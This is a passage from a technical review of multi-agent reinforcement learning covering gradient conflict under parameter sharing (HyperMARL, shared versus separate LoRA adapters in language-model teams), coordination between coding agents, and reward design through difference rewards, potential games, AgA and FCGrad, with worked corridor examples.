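The simplest version of HyperMARL shows how. It sets θᵢ = wᵢ + b, where wᵢ belongs to agent i and all agents share b. Suppose two agents have opposite gradients, Z₁ = v and Z₂ = −v. In a fully shared network without identifiers, these gradients cancel and neither agent improves. In this version of HyperMARL, they cancel only in b, while w₁ moves along v and w₂ along −v, so both agents make as much progress as they would with separate networks. Their gradients with respect to ψ still conflict, with a cosine of −0.5.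 Agents can therefore specialize despite measured conflict if each has enough parameters of its own.

Without b, this version is identical to training separate networks. The more complex version passes each eᵢ through a hidden layer, so the agents share most of ψ, and each new agent adds only one short list of numbers. However, this hypernetwork is large. With 64 hidden units, its last layer needs 65 numbers for every weight it generates, so it has more parameters than separate networks of the size it generates unless the team has more than about 65 agents, and the largest teams in the experiments had 30.

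HyperMARL did well in tasks that require different roles. In a task where four agents should each collect a different item of food, it matched separate networks, while shared networks with identifiers did worse. The shared networks still did worse when Tessera and colleagues gave them as many parameters as HyperMARL, so parameter count does not explain this difference. In a task where 17 agents control a simulated humanoid, HyperMARL outperformed a shared network and matched methods with separate policy networks.

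Shared networks sometimes handled different roles well. When robots had to reach different goals and received frequent rewards for getting closer, a shared network with identifiers did about as well as HyperMARL in teams of two and four, but HyperMARL did better with eight robots. HyperMARL also did better than DiCo, which fixes the amount of diversity in advance, although a suitable amount was hard to find for the larger teams.

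The comparisons with other remedies are less evenly matched. HyperMARL performed about as well as SePS in four landmark tasks, but the researchers tuned HyperMARL's learning rate and size for each task and used the published settings for SePS. HyperMARL also performed about as well as Kaleidoscope on four simulated robots with the same base algorithm, although Kaleidoscope used five networks to estimate returns and HyperMARL used two.

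Tuning can matter more than the choice of architecture. In simulated battles with 20 units, the best of 24 HyperMARL settings won 45% of the time, and the best of three settings for a shared network won 42%, a difference within the margin of error. Another HyperMARL setting with the same learning rate won only 9%. *PC3D* (2026), which adapts a shared policy to each agent's situation, compared a hypernetwork with a simpler method that rescales and shifts the policy network's internal features. The hypernetwork was competitive in one benchmark but clearly worse in level-based foraging.

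Büchi, Flageat and colleagues object in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that HyperMARL ties each agent to one behavior for a whole episode. Their hypernetwork runs again whenever an event, such as a door opening, changes the task, and it outputs only a small adjustment to the last layer of a shared policy. They report that theirs was the only method tested that could solve tasks where agents have to exchange roles partway through. In principle, a HyperMARL agent can also change roles if its observations reveal the event, but its network then has to learn every role the agent may need.

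### Whether less conflict causes better learning

In the Specialization game, HyperMARL had less gradient conflict and got more reward than a shared network with identifiers. In the food-collecting task, Tessera and colleagues measured the variance of the gradients instead, and HyperMARL's was lower. Variance is how much a gradient changes from one sample of experience to another, so agents can have low variance and still have gradients that point in opposite directions.

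In HyperMARL, the experiment closest to a causal test gives the hypernetwork the observation along with the agent's identity. This change lowered performance in both the food-collecting and humanoid tasks, which is good evidence that keeping the two inputs apart matters within HyperMARL. However, the altered hypernetwork has to generate new weights for every observation, which could make learning harder even if the agents' gradients agreed.

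Each of the other remedies changes more than conflict. SePS changes how much data each network receives, and masks change how many weights each agent can use. A direct test would reduce only the conflict, for example by projecting the agents' gradients as PCGrad does, and keep the network, its inputs and its training data the same. Suppressing conflict directly in the small network that drew grids and answered questions about them left the final score about the same. None of these parameter-sharing studies reports such a test for agents, so lower conflict may be one cause of their better results or only a side effect of giving each agent more control over its own behavior.

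## Language-model teams that share a model or a codebase

When one language model plays several roles, training it for one role changes parameters that the other roles use, as in smaller shared networks. The model can tell the roles apart by the prompt, which works like an agent identifier but also describes the job, such as searching for evidence or writing an answer. Language models can also affect each other without sharing a policy, for example when two coding agents edit the same program.

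### How a team with roles learns

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Reinforcement learning can treat a whole response as one action and reward it if an automatic check finds the result correct. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

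If half the responses get a reward of 1 and half get 0, their advantages are about 1 and −1. Training then makes the tokens in the better responses more likely.

The comparison is fair only if every response in a group answers the same prompt. In a team, prompts diverge after the first turn because they include what other agents have written. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in teams such as a coder that writes a program and a tester that writes tests for it, with both revising their work for up to four turns. At each turn, the method samples four candidates from an agent, compares only those four, and continues with the best one. On contest programming problems, ordinary GRPO lowered the score of a team of 8-billion-parameter models from 17.6% to 10.3%, while the new method raised it to 18.1%. The roles were the same in both cases, so the drop is not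 evidence of a conflict between coder and tester.

Each agent in these teams receives a team reward plus a reward for its own role. The coder's role reward depends on how many trusted tests its program passes, and the tester's depends on whether a correct reference program passes the tester's tests. A tester could earn its role reward by writing trivial tests that any program passes, but these would not help the coder find mistakes. The team reward discourages this because it depends on how well the coder's program does on the trusted tests.

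Roles can also have separate policies without each needing a full copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the base model fixed and trains only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. Each role can have its own adapter while sharing the same base model.

### Do separate policies score higher?

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared shared and separate adapters in three kinds of team:

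- **Generator and evaluator:** one role answers, and the other accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism.
- **Voting:** three solvers answer independently, and an aggregator selects or combines their answers.
- **Orchestrator and workers:** an orchestrator proposes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

Every role receives a reward of 1 if the team's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The table shows how many percentage points higher each team scored with separate policies than with a shared one. Both papers used Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Each row for Zhao and colleagues is an average over three benchmarks.

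| Team and task | Source | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder and tester, code | Zhao and colleagues | – | +2.4 | – | +1.2 |
| Reasoner and tool user, math | Zhao and colleagues | – | −2.1 | – | +3.9 |
| Generator and evaluator, math | Zeng and colleagues | +10.1 | +7.1 | +9.4 | – |
| Voting, math | Zeng and colleagues | +0.3 | +4.4 | +8.8 | – |
| Orchestrator and workers, math | Zeng and colleagues | +4.5 | +3.1 | −1.7 | – |
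| Generator and evaluator, code | Zeng and colleagues | +2.1 | +6.5 | −7.8 | – |
| Voting, code | Zeng and colleagues | +1.4 | +2.2 | +2.5 | – |
| Orchestrator and workers, code | Zeng and colleagues | +1.3 | +2.8 | +2.3 | – |

Separate policies usually did better, but their lead did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. In math, it grew with size for voting teams and disappeared for teams with an orchestrator. Zeng and colleagues trained each team only once and treat differences below about 2 points as ties. The largest result in favor of sharing, 7.8 points, is misleading because the run with separate policies ended early. When they compared the runs over roughly the same number of steps, the gap was 1.8 points, within the margin of error.

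Zhao and colleagues suggest that whether agents should share a policy depends on how much their roles overlap. Coding and testing are distinct skills, so separate policies help, whereas a math agent that runs calculations also has to reason and can benefit from the reasoner's data. This explanation fits the results for the 1.7B models but not the 8B models, which did better on math with separate policies even though the roles were the same. Much of that advantage comes from two competition exams with 30 problems each, so a few problems could account for it.

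The same paper provides evidence that roles with separate policies specialize. On a task that required finding a path across a 10-by-10 grid, a 1.7B team with separate policies solved 96% of the problems, but only 6% after the researchers swapped the two agents' policies. A team with a shared policy also solved 96%, so this specialization was not necessary for good performance.

### Leads that change during training

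Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a searcher and a generator to answer questions from Wikipedia. The searcher makes up to four searches, and the generator then either answers from the documents or abstains. Let s be 1 if the evidence is sufficient, v be 1 if the generator abstains, and a be 1 if its answer is correct, with each 0 otherwise. The rewards are

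searcher: s(1 − v)

generator: sa + (1 − s)v.

If the evidence is insufficient and the generator abstains, the generator receives 1 and the searcher receives 0. If the evidence is sufficient but the generator answers wrongly, the searcher receives 1 and the generator receives 0. Both objectives are highest when the searcher finds sufficient evidence and the generator answers correctly.

A generator that sees few difficult but answerable cases during training can learn to abstain too often, which also denies the searcher a reward for finding good evidence. Park and colleagues counter this by adding irrelevant documents to sufficient evidence during training. Without those examples, average accuracy on seven question sets fell by 2.6 points, even though the researchers had turned abstention off for the test.

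In Park and colleagues' main experiments, the searcher and generator shared one model. They also compared a shared adapter with two separate adapters on Qwen3-8B, each half the size so that the total number of trained parameters was equal. The shared policy was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate policies overtook it, and their lead kept growing. Park and colleagues suggest that sharing initially helps the roles learn from each other but later makes their objectives interfere.

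Different learning rates could also explain part of this pattern. The shared adapter used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for both roles. With separate adapters, the generator kept that rate, but the searcher used 2 × 10⁻⁶ because the researchers had tuned the rates for stability. The searcher's learning rate was therefore five times as high in the shared run, which could have sped up early learning and made later learning less stable.

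The voting teams in Zeng and colleagues' math experiments showed the opposite pattern. Separate policies learned faster, but their accuracy later fell or stalled while the shared policies kept improving. At the last step tested in both runs, the shared policy was ahead by 2.3 points at 0.6B, 5.8 at 1.7B and 1.9 at 4B, so which arrangement scores higher can depend on when training stops. The earlier table does not show this lead because it compares each run's best result within the first 300 steps.

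### How a short response can dominate the gradient

One reason for the shared policies' slow start in Zeng and colleagues' experiments is the way the training loss combines responses of different lengths. The loss first averages over the tokens in each response and then over the S responses:

L = (1/S) Σ (1/nᵢ) Σ ℓᵢₜ,

where nᵢ is the number of tokens in response i and ℓᵢₜ is the loss on token t of that response. A token in a short response therefore has more weight than a token in a long one.

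In the 1.7B voting team with a shared policy, a solver's response to a math problem averaged 2,241 tokens and the aggregator's averaged 163, so each aggregator token had about 14 times the weight of a solver token. The aggregator wrote about 2.4% of the tokens but one of the team's four responses, so its share of the gradient would be 25% if all responses contributed equally. Zeng and colleagues measured a share of 76% to 90%, where a role's share is the norm of its gradient divided by the sum of all the roles' gradient norms.

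Random variation explains part of this excess. Suppose every token's gradient were an independent random vector of the same typical length. An average of n such vectors has a length proportional to 1/√n, so shorter responses leave larger gradients. With one aggregator and three solvers, the aggregator's share would be

(1/√163) / (1/√163 + √3/√2241) ≈ 68%.

Response length does not fully explain the imbalance, because the same calculation gives 59% for the 4B voting team, where the measured share was 91% to 96%. Length does fit the results for code, where the aggregator and the solvers wrote responses of similar length and the aggregator's share was 15% to 33%, close to an equal division. When Zeng and colleagues recalculated the math gradients by averaging over all tokens, the share of the role with shorter responses fell to about an equal division or less.

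This imbalance also exists when agents don't share a policy. In the 1.7B voting team with separate policies, the aggregator produced 78% to 89% of the total gradient, but this could only change its own adapter. With a shared policy, the aggregator's gradient also changes the parameters that the solvers use.

Park and colleagues average their losses over all tokens in a batch instead of within each response. This may help explain why their shared policy did not start slowly, although the two studies also differ in their tasks and rewards.

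### How much reweighting helps

Zeng and colleagues tested the explanation by multiplying each role's loss by the ratio of its average response length to the average for all roles. This moved the shared gradient toward the solvers. They tried this only on the 1.7B voting team on math, so the next table covers one team, with one training run per version.

They compared learning speeds two runs at a time, counting the steps each run needed to reach 90% of the smaller of the two improvements over the untrained team. The 109 steps for separate policies and the 136 for the reweighted policy come from different pairings, but they are comparable because the reported accuracies imply a target of about 44% in both.

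| Version | Steps to 90% of common gain | Best accuracy (step) | Change from best to last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy | 281 | 48.6% (400) | −0.9 points |
| Shared policy, reweighted | 136 | 49.2% (190) | −14.5 points |
| Separate policies | 109 | 50.9% (190) | −10.2 points |

Reweighting removed 84% of the delay but closed a smaller share of the gap in the solvers' own accuracy. Early in training, solvers with a separate policy were 7.3 points more accurate than those with the ordinary shared policy, and reweighting closed 56% of that gap. At each run's best point, the gap was 4.9 points, and reweighting closed 43% of it. The remaining gap might come from interference between the roles or from the optimizer, which scales each update using running statistics that all roles share under a shared policy.

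The reweighted policy, like the separate policies, declined late in training. The separate policies declined partly because the solvers' adapter took three update steps for every batch of problems, one for each solver, while the aggregator's took one. When Zeng and colleagues merged the solvers' three steps into one, accuracy kept rising and reached 60.9% at step 470. In this team, the number of updates mattered more than whether the roles shared a policy.

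### Objectives or weighting?

The delay could have another cause if the roles' gradients pointed in opposite directions. Zeng and colleagues' measurements suggest that they were closer to perpendicular. Besides each role's share, they report its projection, the fraction of the combined gradient that the role contributes along the combined direction. If one role has a share of 54.2%, the other has 45.8%, and their gradients are perpendicular, the first role's projection is

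0.542² / (0.542² + 0.458²) ≈ 58.3%.

The 0.6B voting team's aggregator had a lowest share of 54.2% and a lowest projection of 58.3%. If both come from the same point in training, they fit perpendicular gradients. A cosine of −0.5 between the gradients would have given a projection of 66% at that share. The other two-role teams also have shares and projections close to those of perpendicular gradients.

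This suggests dilution rather than conflict, since most of each shared step went toward improving the aggregator without directly opposing the solvers. But noise may hide a weak, consistent conflict, because the noise in two gradients with millions of components is nearly always close to perpendicular.

All roles received the same reward, so their objectives did not diverge. But this reward gave solvers misleading feedback, because a solver with a wrong answer was still rewarded whenever the team was right. In the math voting teams, about a quarter of the rewarded solver responses were wrong. When Zeng and colleagues instead rewarded each solver for its own answer, the best accuracy of the 1.7B team with separate policies rose from 50.9% to 56.0%.

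Park and colleagues also found that a shared reward can be worse than a separate reward for each role. Average accuracy fell by 1.6 points when they rewarded the searcher for the generator's correct answers instead of for evidence the generator could use. Rewarding the searcher for sufficient evidence alone lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, but most of that drop came from one set of 125 questions.

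Zeng and colleagues tested reweighting in only one team, where the weighting caused most of the shared policy's delay. Sharing the policy did not cause the separate problem with the solvers' reward.

### One model in every role

A team may not need specialists. Zeng and colleagues trained one model to solve problems alone, then used copies of it in every role without training them as a team. On math, this team did better than the trained orchestrator teams at all three model sizes, scoring up to 8.1 points higher than the version with separate policies. It also did better than the trained voting teams, except at 1.7B, where it scored 0.7 points lower than the version with separate policies.

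Only the generator and evaluator with separate policies outperformed the same model playing both roles, by 3.3 to 9.1 points on math. The two agents learned complementary behavior. Late in training, the 4B generator hit its length limit before finishing 60% of its first attempts, but 98% of the attempts it finished were correct. The evaluator sent back the unfinished attempts, and the generator completed many of them on a later turn. This raised accuracy from 40% on the first attempt to 75% at the end.

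The team's advantage came largely from having more tokens to work with. A single 4B model allowed one response of up to 15,360 tokens scored 76.3%, slightly above the best score of 75.2% for the team, whose generator was limited to 5,120 tokens per attempt. The generator had learned a useful role, but at 1.7B and 4B, a fixed rule that sent back every unfinished attempt worked about as well as the trained evaluator.

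### Two agents in one codebase

Agents that work on the same text can adapt to each other's habits even if they have separate policies. In one of Zeng and colleagues' programming teams, 0.6B workers stopped adding the marker that ends a block of code. The automatic checker would have rejected their programs, but it only checked the synthesizer's final version, which included the marker, so the team lost no reward. The missing marker would have mattered if another agent had tried to use the workers' code directly.

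Coding agents often edit separate copies of a program, which a tool such as Git then merges. Git reports a conflict when two agents change the same lines, but edits to different lines can also be incompatible. Suppose one agent renames a function and updates every existing call to it, while another adds a new file that calls the function by its old name. Git merges the two edits without warning, and the program fails when it reaches the new call.

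*CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for pairs of coding agents, gives each agent a feature to build and lets them message each other. It instructs them to announce their approach early, state which files and lines they will edit, divide any shared file into separate sections, and send a summary at the end. Dividing the lines prevents the conflicts that Git can detect, but it does not prevent the renaming problem unless the agents also discuss what their code will do.

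*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies two agents with different requirements for one codebase. By default, each agent knows only its own requirement, but in some versions the two can communicate. The final program has to satisfy both requirements. Such a program exists for every pair, even the pairs the paper calls contradictory, so if the agents fail, it isn't because their objectives have no common optimum.

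Some requirements are incompatible. For example, one user may want a search with no results to return an error, while another wants the same search to return an empty list. If neither will accept an option that switches between the two, no program can satisfy both, however well the agents communicate, and someone has to change a requirement. In the renaming example, by contrast, one message with the new name would have prevented the conflict.

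Agents can also make incompatible choices even when their requirements agree. Suppose one agent writes a file that the other must read, and any of four formats would work as long as both use the same one. If they choose independently and at random, they match only a quarter of the time. The coin-tossing taxis had the same problem.

Comparing one agent with two on the same requirements measures how much performance drops when the work is divided, but it doesn't show why the pair fails. A more informative test would also include a pair in which both agents know both requirements, with and without messages. If this pair succeeds without messages, the original failure came from missing information. If it succeeds only with messages, the agents had trouble coordinating their choices. If it fails even with messages, but a single agent succeeds, the agents probably don't use what they know or don't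 keep to what they agreed.

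## Separate agents with separate rewards in one environment

Two coding agents can break each other's work without sharing any parameters. Agents can interfere with each other in this way in any shared environment, even if they all behave identically, because each agent's actions change the rewards available to the others.

### A crowded corridor

Suppose n robots have separate networks and separate rewards but share one corridor. Robot i chooses how much to use it, xᵢ, and X is the total use by all robots. Crowding slows every trip, so each unit of use is worth 1 − X, and robot i earns

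xᵢ(1 − X).

If robot i increases its use slightly, its reward changes at a rate of 1 − X − xᵢ. It gains 1 − X from the extra trips and loses xᵢ because its existing trips take longer. The other robots' trips slow down too, which reduces their total reward by X − xᵢ, but this loss doesn't affect robot i's reward.

At a Nash equilibrium, every robot's own slope is 0, so xᵢ = 1 − X for all of them. Each robot then uses 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)², for a total of n/(n + 1)². The total reward is X(1 − X), which peaks at ¼ when X = ½. At equilibrium, the robots therefore earn this share of the best total:

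4n / (n + 1)².

| Robots | Total use at equilibrium | Each robot earns | Each could earn | Share of best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 4% |

Specialization does not cause this loss, because the robots all behave the same way and any measure of their diversity would be 0. But each robot's objective conflicts with the collective one. When the robots use the corridor equally and X is between ½ and n/(n + 1), each robot earns more by increasing its use, which lowers their total reward.

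Enlarging the corridor would not increase the robots' share of the best total. If its capacity grew with the number of robots, so that each unit of use was worth 1 − X/n, the robots would use n times as much and still earn the same share. Assigning a hundred robots in pairs to fifty separate corridors would raise their share to 89%. The steep decline depends on this reward formula, and in some routing problems the relative loss has a limit that does not rise with the number of drivers.

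### Paying agents for what they add

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer design rewards so that agents who each maximize their own reward together improve a collective objective. In their experiments, these rewards worked better than giving every agent the team's total reward or using a simple version of an economic remedy that makes agents bear the costs they impose on others.

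Researchers now call rewards of this kind difference rewards. If G is the collective objective, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i),

where the other agents' actions are the same in both terms. In the corridor, this works out to

Dᵢ = xᵢ(1 − X) − xᵢ(X − xᵢ),

which is what the robot earns minus what its use costs the others. The slope of Dᵢ with respect to xᵢ is 1 − 2X, the same as the slope of the total reward. The slopes match because G without robot i does not depend on xᵢ, so subtracting it has no effect on the slope. Every robot now follows the collective gradient, and robots that start at the old equilibrium reduce their use until X = ½.

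*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls a system "factored" if no agent can raise its own reward by a change that lowers the collective objective. Difference rewards and a common reward both have this property, yet the coin-tossing taxis still got stuck at 1.5 out of 2. A factored system has no conflict between individual and collective objectives, but it can still settle into a poor equilibrium.

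A weaker condition is that any change benefiting every agent also benefits the collective. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* warns that systems can meet this condition and still quickly reach the minimum of the collective objective. The corridor meets the condition, since the total must rise if every robot earns more, yet a hundred robots lose 96% of the best total.

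Rewarding every robot with the whole total would also give each of them the slope 1 − 2X, but this reward would be harder to learn from. Du and colleagues note that individual rewards are easier to learn from than a shared one, although they bring many suboptimal equilibria. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* reports that difference rewards are usually far easier to learn from than a team reward. To see why in the corridor, suppose the robots are at the old equilibrium and the total use of all robots except robot i changes slightly as they explore. This changes the team reward (n − 1)/2 times as much as it changes robot i's difference reward, or 4.5 times with ten robots and 49.5 times with a hundred. Robot i's own use has the same effect on both rewards, so that effect is much harder to detect in the team reward.

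The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is another way to measure an agent's contribution. It is the average of what the agent adds when agents join one at a time, taken over every possible order. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) shows that when agents interact, an agent's contribution must depend on which others are present, and the Shapley value is only one way to average these contributions.

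In the corridor, this average creates the wrong incentive. Suppose one robot's use is 0.1 and another's is 0.5. The robot with the lower use adds 0.09 to the total if it is alone but lowers it by 0.01 if the other robot is already there. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.04, which equals its current reward of 0.1 × (1 − 0.6). Shapley values match current rewards for any number of robots in this game, so rewarding the robots with their Shapley values would leave the equilibrium unchanged.

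### What difference rewards require

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what would have happened without the agent. According to *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), this requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to the same state. A corridor robot can calculate Dᵢ from xᵢ and X only if it knows the formula for everyone's reward.

It may also be unclear what "without the agent" means. A robot in an aisle can't simply be removed, so the designer has to choose a default action for comparison, such as standing still, which might block the aisle. A variant called aristocrat utility avoids this choice by subtracting the average reward the team would receive if the agent followed its current policy. Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA), a widely used training method, applies the same idea to a learned estimate of the return,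 so it doesn't need the reward function.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar comparison for teams that collaborate on a prompt. It removes one agent, keeps the other agents and the collaboration protocol the same, and credits the removed agent with the difference in the final reward. This difference does not measure how well a team trained without that agent would do, because the others might have learned to do its job.

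### One function for everyone's incentives

In the corridor, each robot follows its own reward, but together they behave as if they were all climbing a single function. A game is a potential game if it has such a function, φ, called the potential. Whenever one agent changes its action alone, φ changes by the same amount as that agent's reward. A broader definition requires only that the two changes be proportional. The corridor's potential is

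φ = X − ½X² − ½Σxᵢ².

The slope of φ with respect to xᵢ is 1 − X − xᵢ, which is also the slope of robot i's own reward. If the robots take small enough gradient steps, they climb φ and settle at the equilibrium. As at the packing station, larger groups need smaller steps. The learning rate has to be below 2/(n + 1), which is 0.18 for ten robots and 0.02 for a hundred.

The potential can rise while the collective objective falls. If ten robots start with equal use at the level that maximizes their total reward, and each then learns from its own reward, the potential φ rises from 0.36 to 0.45 while the total reward drops from 0.25 to 0.083. Difference rewards prevent this by making the total reward the potential. Every common-reward game is also a potential game, with the common reward as its potential.

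### Agents that go in circles

Many games have no potential function, and agents that follow their own gradients in them may never converge. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) separates the part of a game that behaves like a potential game from the part that makes agents cycle. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) extends the analysis.

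Suppose each agent has a loss that it tries to lower. Let ξ be the list of all agents' gradients, each taken with respect to that agent's own parameters, and let the matrix J describe how each entry of ξ changes with each parameter. Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

J = S + A, where S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and A = ½(J − Jᵀ).

Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. If A is 0 everywhere, the two agents affect each other's gradients equally, and the game is a potential game. If S is 0 everywhere, their effects are equal and opposite, and Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, by analogy with physical systems that conserve energy.

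The simplest examples have two agents that control one number each, x and y.

| Losses | ξ | Rows of J | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy and xy | (y, x) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | Potential |
| xy and −xy | (y, −x) | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | Hamiltonian |

When both agents have the loss xy, gradient steps lower this shared loss. As in the earlier product game, the agents can get stuck at (0, 0), a poor Nash equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues use this example to argue that a learning method should not seek every Nash equilibrium.

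Suppose one agent controls x and has loss xy, while another controls y and has loss −xy. The first does better when x and y have opposite signs, and the second does better when they have the same sign, so each move gives the other agent a reason to move again. Under simultaneous gradient descent with infinitely small steps, they circle (0, 0) forever at a constant distance. With a learning rate of 0.1, they spiral outward by about 0.5% per step and are 64% farther away after 100 steps.

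Balduzzi and colleagues correct this with symplectic gradient adjustment, which replaces ξ with

ξ + λAᵀξ.

In the circling example, Aᵀξ is (x, y), so a step against it leads straight toward (0, 0). With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the agents now get about 9% closer each step. An earlier method, consensus optimization, used all of J in place of A. Letcher and colleagues show that this method can lead agents with a common loss to the worst possible point, because it also changes the part of the game where ordinary gradient steps already work. In a potential game, A is 0, so symplectic adjustment has no effect.

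For the same reason, this adjustment can't help in the corridor. The corridor is a potential game, so the robots would still settle at the wasteful equilibrium. The method can stop agents from going in circles but doesn't change what is best for each of them.

Directly opposed interests don't always lead to circling. In an example from Letcher and colleagues, the losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²) add up to 0, but the game has a potential because neither agent's best move depends on what the other does.

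### Adding the collective gradient

A method can improve the collective outcome only by changing what the agents learn to maximize. Researchers often test such methods in two grid games where agents collect apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so picking too many leaves fewer for everyone later. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if too much waste builds up, but agents are rewarded only for collecting apples, not for cleaning.

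Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, propose Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA). Let ξ again be the agents' own gradients, let c be the gradient of the collective loss, and let h be the gradient of ½‖c‖². The agents take their steps against

c + λ(ξ + h).

The size of λ is fixed in advance, and its sign at each step is the sign of (c · h)(ξ · h + ‖h‖²). Li and colleagues prove that near a point where c is 0, this choice of sign turns the update toward the point if it is stable and away if it is unstable. Their proof uses the rate of change at λ = 0, so it supports only small adjustments, but they set the size of λ to 100 in their main experiments.

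Suppose ten robots use the corridor equally, the collective loss is the negative of the total reward, and λ is always 100. The robots' own gradients would then pull them slightly past the best total use, to X = 0.511. With the sign rule, X moves toward ½ from either side, but the update doesn't shrink to 0 as X approaches ½, so steps of a fixed size overshoot.

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, five agents trained with AgA reached an average total reward of 105 in Cleanup, about 56% more than the next best method. In Harvest, their total was 33.6 higher than the next best method's. AgA also divided the rewards more equally. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, it scored 0.96 in Cleanup, compared with 0.84 for agents trained only on their own rewards. These averages come from three training runs.

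Two features of these experiments make it harder to attribute the results to the gradient adjustment. The agents shared one set of policy parameters under every method except training on individual rewards, so differences from that method could also come from parameter sharing. AgA's collective loss also included a term meant to make rewards more equal, which could explain some of the improvement in equality.

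### When the total rises and one agent loses

A method that follows only the collective gradient can reduce the reward of an agent that already earns little. Suppose two corridor robots have uses of 0.6 and 0.1, so they earn 0.18 and 0.03. With difference rewards, both have a slope of −0.4, so they reduce their use by equal amounts. When total use reaches ½, their uses are 0.5 and 0. Total reward has risen from 0.21 to its maximum of 0.25, but the robot that earned 0.03 now earns nothing.

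Kim and Sycara's FCGrad adapts PCGrad to separate rewards. Each agent computes the gradient of its own return, g₁, and the gradient of the average return, g₂. If the two conflict, the agent follows the projected gradient of whichever return is lower. Otherwise, it follows (1 − β)g₁ + βg₂, where the designer chooses the weight β.

In the corridor, the robot with a use of 0.1 has conflicting gradients, so the projection leaves its use unchanged, as PCGrad did with the charger. The other robot's gradients agree, and it reduces its use to about 0.45. Both robots now earn more, about 0.045 and 0.20 respectively, and together they earn 99% of the best total.

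Kim and Sycara also prove that each agent's return converges to the average, provided that conflict keeps recurring while the two differ. The corridor robots' gradients keep conflicting, but the robots remain unequal because the proof assumes that the projected gradient never approaches 0, and here it is exactly 0. For the same reason, ten robots with equal use and a starting total above 10/11 would stop just below 10/11, earning a third of the best total. As with PCGrad, this may seldom happen in large networks. Kim and Sycara acknowledge that the proof's other condition, recurring conflict, may also fail.

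The FCGrad experiments used four agents with separate networks and fixed starting positions, some near the apples and others farther away. In Cleanup, training on the collective return led one agent to take most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. This specialization helped the group but reduced the cleaning agent's own return. FCGrad produced about the same average return, but spread it roughly evenly across the four agents.

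The table shows the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same and 0.75 when one of four agents earns everything. Inequity aversion lowers an agent's reward when it earns more or less than the others.

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return only | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own return only | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Fixed weights on both gradients | 0.266 | 0.146 |
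| PCGrad | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| AgA | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, fixed weights account for most of the improvement over training on the collective return, and the projection adds little. In Harvest, the projection matters more. Equality alone is not a good measure of success, since inequity aversion produced the most equal returns in Harvest but performed poorly overall.

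AgA had the best results in Cleanup in Li and colleagues' tests, but it struggled to learn Cleanup here. The two studies differ in the number of agents, their starting positions, whether they share parameters, and the collective objective, so it is unclear which difference matters. Still, AgA's success does not seem to transfer easily to separate agents.

Equalizing returns can also lower the total return. Kim and Sycara modified a game in which two agents, one red and one green, collect red and green coins. An agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. In their version, 15 out of 16 coins are green. The total is highest when each agent collects only its own color, but the green agent then earns 15 times as much as the red one. If every coin is collected, equal returns require the red agent to take about 23% of the green coins,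 which lowers the total by 44%. FCGrad brought the two returns close together, but a designer who cares only about the total would consider that a failure.

### Who has to cooperate with the method

AgA needs all the agents' losses and parameters in one place during training. That is reasonable when one company trains a whole fleet, but competing companies are unlikely to share this information. With FCGrad, each agent trains on its own observations and needs only reward information from the others, though the method still depends on them reporting their rewards honestly.

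The agents also have to keep using the changed objective. Suppose ten robots have reached the best total, with each using 0.05 and receiving a reward of 0.025. If one goes back to maximizing its own reward, it increases its use to 0.275 and receives 0.076, about three times as much as before. The other nine each lose 45% of their reward. A single owner can prevent this by training every robot on the same objective, but if the robots have different owners, each owner has a reason to switch its robot back to maximizing its own reward.

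## Is conflict an unavoidable result of scale?

A hundred robots in one corridor waste a far larger share of what they could earn than two robots do, so it may seem that conflict simply comes with size. One argument for this view has four premises:

1. Larger systems specialize more.
2. Specialized agents do best with different values of something they share.
3. Those different optima exert conflicting pressures on it.
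4. Nobody can remove these pressures as the system grows.

This argument fails if any premise is false, but large systems may still have conflict for other reasons. For example, the corridor robots conflict even though they all behave alike. A designer can also scale a system by adding agents, enlarging the task or enlarging the model, and a premise may be true for one kind of growth and false for another.

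### Do larger groups specialize more?

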